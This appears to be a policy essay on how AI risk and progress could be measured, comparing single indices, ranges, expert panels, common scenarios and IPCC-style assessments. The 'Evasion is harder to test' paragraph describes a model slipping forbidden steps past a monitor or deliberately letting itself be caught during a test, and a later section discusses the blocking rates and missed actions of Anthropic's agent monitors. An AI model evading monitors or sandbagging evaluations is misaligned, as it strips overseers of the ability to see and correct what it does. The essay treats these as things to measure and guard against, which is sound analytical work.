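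Kaplan raised both problems about a limit on loss. Forecasters could largely avoid them by using a number only for research, but governments may soon put it to other uses, as they did with the IPCC's global warming potentials. If AI forecasters made one number famous, regulators looking for a threshold would probably turn to it first.

Nobody can manipulate equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), so it is protected from Goodhart's law. The returns to software research are partly protected, because a company cannot decide how hard the next discovery will be. But a company can choose which data to publish, and outsiders depend on those data to estimate the returns.

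### Harms that need not move together

A headline number for AI risk would have to cover several kinds of harm with different causes. The Frontier Model Forum describes a way to assess one kind, the misuse of AI to build biological weapons. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and measure how much the model helps. The result is weak evidence about whether people could lose control of the same model, which depends on how the model behaves and how well people can monitor it. It is even weaker evidence about job losses, which also depend on how cheaply and quickly employers can adopt AI.

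One of these risks can rise while another falls. If a company publishes the full weights of an old model, misuse becomes easier even though the most capable AI is no better. Better monitoring could reduce the danger of losing control of AI without saving any jobs. Lower AI prices could put people out of work even if AI gained no new abilities.

One response is to combine the risks in an index. MacKenzie (2015), in *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices*, found that Google Scholar listed 980 results for "risk index" from 2001 and 4,460 from 2011, and called for more careful study of how people build such indices. Suppose an AI index averages scores out of ten for misuse, loss of control and job loss. If the scores change from 2, 6 and 4 to 6, 2 and 4, the average stays at 4. A health ministry worried about engineered diseases should be alarmed by the rise in misuse, but the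 index would not show it. Doubling the weight on misuse would make the index rise from 3.5 to 4.5, while doubling the weight on loss of control would make it fall from 4.5 to 3.5. Evidence cannot settle which weights are right, because they depend on how much people care about each harm.

Defenders of a single number can reply that general capability contributes to all three harms, much as warming contributes to floods, heatwaves and crop failures. A more capable model will often be more dangerous in several ways, which is a good reason to track capability. But two companies with equally capable models can pose very different risks. Lorica argues that the share of AI development done by AI and people's ability to monitor these systems deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

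### Which objections a range would answer

Publishing a range would solve most of the problem with Ana's and Ben's forecasts. If they each reported the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 10 per cent as well as the median, anyone who knew that their distributions were lognormal could calculate both spreads, and from those every other probability. An unusual distribution would take more than two numbers to describe. For example, a forecaster who expects either a breakthrough within two years or a twenty-year pause could report the same median and range as Ben but think arrival around year six very unlikely.

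A range can also be falsely precise if it is too narrow. When almost half of all projections miss by more than two stated standard deviations, the errors are roughly as large as they would be if the true spread were three times the stated one. Tripling Ana's spread would make her forecast the same as Ben's. Even doubling it would raise her chance of arrival within two years from 0.3 per cent to about 8.5 per cent, close to the point at which the precaution becomes worth buying. Forecasters should therefore publish how often past outcomes fell within their ranges, so that readers can correct for overconfidence.

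If forecasters gave a range of one to fifty years for every AI ability, they would rarely be wrong, but no minister could use their forecasts to decide what to prepare for first. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) discusses the same choice between safety and precision in physics, where scientists have periodically adjusted the recommended values of physical constants since 1929.

Experts can herd on a range as easily as on a single value, since they can copy each other's margins too. Goodhart's law applies with or without a range, because error bars do not change what a company gains by improving its score. A range also cannot show how the risks of different harms have changed. If an index is 4, give or take 0.5, the health ministry knows how precise the average is but cannot tell whether the risk of an engineered disease has tripled.

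## Agreeing on several measures or on common questions

Forecasters could agree on a small set of measures instead of one, so that an average would not hide a rise in one kind of risk. They could also leave the values open and agree on which questions to ask, which scenarios to assume, or how to summarise the evidence at regular intervals.

### A small set of measures

Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors and people no longer control the process. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he suggests that developers track three things besides pretraining loss:

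- how capable a model is after all its training, including reinforcement learning (RL)
- how well it can evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research.

The first would capture gains from RL that don't show up in loss. The second matters because a very capable model is less dangerous if people can see what it is doing. The third gives some idea of how soon the other two results will be out of date.

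Outsiders can already measure capability after full training. Epoch AI scores a model on its index only if the model has results from at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, because developers might otherwise publish only their best scores. Developers can still train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it may overestimate some models as a result.

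Evasion is harder to test. Testers might give a model an ordinary programming job, tell it to slip in a forbidden step, and count how often a monitor misses the step. Even if the monitor misses only 5 per cent of attempts, a model that makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A model that recognised the test might also let the monitor catch it, so testers need some evidence that it was trying to evade the monitor.

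### What Anthropic measured

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, gives figures on how much of the company's research and development AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic obtained the figures.

To measure AI's share of the work, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI isn't involved, to level 5, where AI works entirely on its own. At level 4, AI does most of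 a task from high-level instructions while people supervise.

By August Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Claude made these ratings itself, so they may be biased. If it wrongly promoted one task in ten to the "led by AI" group, the true share would be about 18 per cent. But the same error would have produced a February figure of about 10 per cent, not less than 1 per cent, so a constant error of that size is unlikely. Claude could still have begun to overrate AI's role as AI's work became more impressive.

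Anthropic reports oversight figures for two kinds of monitoring. One system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. The other reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of those transcripts go to human reviewers.

A low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions, it missed about 2,400 in August, but if it catches half, it missed more than 21,000. The company could distinguish these cases by planting dangerous actions and counting how many the monitor blocks.

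Anthropic measured its compute use over one week in July. It cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model, so a small share for safety does not necessarily mean little effort. The share is more useful for showing whether a company has slowed down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log each computing job's purpose, user, chip type and hours of use, then publish the totals. In its example, research on stronger models takes 66 per cent of compute without pacing and 20 per cent with it.

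Dean and Larsen argue that this basic log would not be enough to verify a slowdown, because a company could disguise forbidden research as something else. They think the error could be about 6 per cent with further auditing measures, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, an auditor could easily tell 20 per cent from 66 per cent, but not from 25 per cent.

### Who checks the measures

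A company that measures itself can choose the method, the dates and what to leave out. Anthropic therefore plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with them.

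METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic shows what such access can achieve. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

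Even a careful outside assessment may not settle whether a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought METR's report showed that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

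METR's central estimate was a doubling, exactly at the threshold, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. If only the part of the acceleration caused by AI counts, the AI Futures Project's conversion gives 1.7 times, below the threshold. More data might narrow the interval, but the company and its critics would still need a neutral body to decide which calculation applies.

### When the measures conflict

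If several measures have limits, developers need a rule for what to do when a model crosses only some of them. Suppose there are four measures, and a dangerous model has an 80 per cent chance of crossing the limit on each, while a model that isn't dangerous has a 5 per cent chance. If the measures' errors are independent, three rules would perform as follows.

| Stop when a model crosses | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
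|---|---|---|
| Any one limit | 0.2 per cent | 19 per cent |
| At least two limits | 3 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| All four limits | 59 per cent | almost none |

Requiring two limits to be crossed looks best in this example because all four measures detect the same danger. Kaplan's measures detect different dangers, so a model of ordinary ability that could evade every monitor might cross only one limit, and a two-limit rule would let it through. Giving each measure its own consequence would be better. For instance, poor results on monitoring could delay a model's use inside the company, while a jump in research speed could trigger an outside review.

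Publishing several numbers also does not stop readers from focusing on one. Anthropic published three kinds of measurement, but IT之家 put the 26 per cent figure in its headline. This was a natural choice because the figure is easy to understand and had risen quickly, but someone who read only the headline would learn nothing about oversight.

### Agreeing on the questions

Forecasters can use a standing panel to agree on questions without agreeing on answers. The organisers define the event precisely, decide who will judge whether it has happened, ask the same experts at regular intervals, and publish the whole distribution of answers. The Forecasting Research Institute already does much of this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a detailed definition and a panel vote to decide whether it has arrived.

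A panel can also ask experts how a policy would change the risk. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 40 per cent without a limit on compute and 30 per cent with it, while another says 4 and 3 per cent. Their estimates of the danger differ tenfold, but both think the limit would reduce it by a quarter. Asking only for the probability of catastrophe would hide this agreement, which may be more useful to a government than the probability itself.

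The experts make the forecasts, which can be checked against events, at least for questions with near deadlines. When experts disagree, the organisers can show the spread of answers and ask for reasons instead of looking for a compromise. But a panel has the blind spots its members share, and the organisers choose the members. The fixed wording of questions also becomes outdated. If a benchmark saturates, the organisers can introduce a harder one and ask about both for a while to connect the old series with the new.

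Readers will probably still quote the median. The organisers could make this less misleading by always giving the 10 and 90 per cent dates in the same sentence.

### Common scenarios

Climate modellers agree on inputs as well as questions. For its 2021 report, the IPCC used five main scenarios, each specifying emissions for the rest of the century. Because modelling groups ran the same scenarios, they could separate the effects of what people might do from scientific uncertainty and the climate's natural variability. The best estimates of warming by the end of the century ranged from 1.4 to 4.4 °C across the scenarios.

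AI forecasters could do the same with compute and policy. In this invented example, two forecasters predict when AI will be able to do all AI research.

| | No limit on compute | Growth in compute halved from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2028 | 2031 |
| Forecaster B | 2032 | 2033 |

If A published only the first scenario and B only the second, readers would see a five-year disagreement and could not tell how much of it came from policy. If both forecasters publish both scenarios, readers can see that they are four years apart at full speed and that A expects the limit to cause three times as much delay as B does. The difference in delay may arise because A thinks research depends on large experiments, while B expects clever researchers to manage with small ones.

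Inputs and results are harder to separate in AI than in climate. People decide on emissions and the climate responds. Modellers would like to treat better algorithms as an input, but AI systems increasingly produce them. A common scenario could fix the amount of compute, the rules on its use and perhaps the start of a slowdown. It should leave each forecaster to calculate algorithmic progress, since one of their main disagreements is about how AI affects research.

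Scenarios can also hide doubtful assumptions. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, discuss IPCC scenarios that kept warming below the agreed limit partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The technologies for this barely existed, and some would have required huge areas of land. Critics thought the IPCC had underplayed how much the scenarios depended on them. An AI scenario with a safe outcome might similarly depend on monitoring tools that nobody has built, so its writers should list any such tools and when developers would need them.

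People may also treat one scenario as a prediction. The IPCC did not assign probabilities to its scenarios, but many researchers and journalists described the one with the highest emissions as "business as usual". In 2020 the researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that this was misleading, because such high emissions had become increasingly unlikely. A panel could reduce this problem for AI by estimating how likely each scenario is, if the scenarios are broad enough to have meaningful probabilities.

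### A regular assessment

Under any of these arrangements, a minister would still need guidance on how to weigh the evidence as a whole. The IPCC provides that guidance for climate, and the International AI Safety Report already does something similar for AI. The report grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and its second edition appeared in February 2026.

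| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Main reports | About every six years | About once a year, with shorter updates between editions |
| Writers | Thousands of volunteer scientists | More than 100 experts |
| Role of governments | Approve the outlines and final content | Nominate advisers, but leave the text to the writers |
| Uncertainty | Fixed terms for likelihood and confidence | Descriptions of the evidence and of disagreements, with no fixed probability scale |

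Governments that approve the IPCC's findings find it harder to disown them later, but approval is too slow for an assessment of AI, which went from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in six years. The second AI report also describes several paths to 2030, in which progress slows or levels off, continues at its present rate, or accelerates because AI speeds up research. These paths are a step towards common scenarios, but forecasters would need numbers for the inputs before they could compare results.

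The AI report could borrow the IPCC's calibrated language, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. The IPCC rates confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Forecasts for the following year could be checked much sooner than climate projections for 2100. If the AI report used "likely" in 30 such forecasts and only 12 came true, readers would know that its writers had been overconfident.

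Pearce and Mahony warn against treating the IPCC as a model that other fields can simply copy. Readers, especially non-scientists, do not fully understand its likelihood terms, so an AI report should print the percentages beside the words. Requiring consensus can also exclude important possibilities. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, some new models suggested that the sea could rise much faster than expected. Experts could not agree on how reliable the models were, so the IPCC left their results out of its headline estimates, though someone planning a coastal city might well have wanted to know about them.

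The same could happen with AI if experts agreed only on modest forecasts and left out the possibility of very rapid progress. Pearce and Mahony suggest that scientific advisers may do better to acknowledge disagreement, since politicians are used to handling it. They also describe a trade-off between global and local knowledge and another between staying out of politics and being useful. The second trade-off applies to the AI report because it does not recommend policies. An assessment cannot guarantee action. For example, emissions kept rising after governments created the IPCC in 1988.

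Pearce and Mahony note that the IPCC's headline findings have been about average global temperature. In the 1980s, some scientists wanted to focus instead on how particular societies could manage climate risks, though the focus on temperature now seems natural. Assessment writers can therefore create a headline parameter by what they put first, even if they never formally adopt one.

### When loss is flat and capability rises

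Two measures differ widely on how much OpenAI's models improved between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Loss fell by only 0.002, about a month's progress at the slow rate of those years. The score on Anthropic's capability index rose from 127 to 149. Epoch AI found that the best models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year on its similar index, and at that rate a 22-point rise would take almost four years.

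| Arrangement | Likely conclusion in spring 2025 |
|---|---|
| A limit on loss alone | The models have hardly changed, so no action is needed |
| Kaplan's measures | Later training has made the models much more capable, so developers should check whether monitoring still works |
| Anthropic's three measurements | Unclear, because they include neither loss nor capability |
| An expert panel | Some dates move closer, and experts disagree about whether the gains will last |
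| Common scenarios | Progress does not depend on pretraining alone, so scenarios based only on larger pretraining runs need revision |
| A regular assessment | Capability has risen and RL is a major cause, but it is uncertain how long this can continue |

Kaplan's measures give the clearest warning because the gap between loss and capability shows where the improvement came from. Anthropic's three measurements cover other questions and would complement Kaplan's set.

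A panel would reveal the main uncertainty. Suppose some experts expected capability to keep rising by 22 points a year and others expected the rate to return to 6. A further 15 points would take eight months at the faster rate and two and a half years at the slower one. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate 15 points would take about 13 months. The published range would have included that figure, although neither group predicted it.

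An assessment might be out of date by the time it is published. Writing on the first International AI Safety Report finished on 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced results from o3 later that month, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication. The shorter updates since then partly solve this problem.

The disagreement between the measures changed direction in 2026, when the fall in loss that Cotra and Denain measured sped up but the rise in the broad capability indexes did not. Someone who watched only loss would have underestimated progress before 2026 and might have overestimated it afterwards.

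### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control over the most capable models:

1. The company monitors models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
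2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings are an obvious place to choose a common set of measures, and Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of that work. The outside auditors could then check the results. But the four layers do not provide for a common measure or limit, an expert panel, common scenarios or a public assessment. Reports to a company's own board also would not let the public compare companies.

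The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms similarly. The US government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing leading models, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that officials have not published its details. Outside researchers therefore cannot build on its measures.

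Amodei's outline for a law goes further. It would make companies assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work on site. It would also slow frontier development and stop AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the accord's measures into law. Without such a law, a company could stop taking part when its results began to look bad, which is when regulators would most need the figures.
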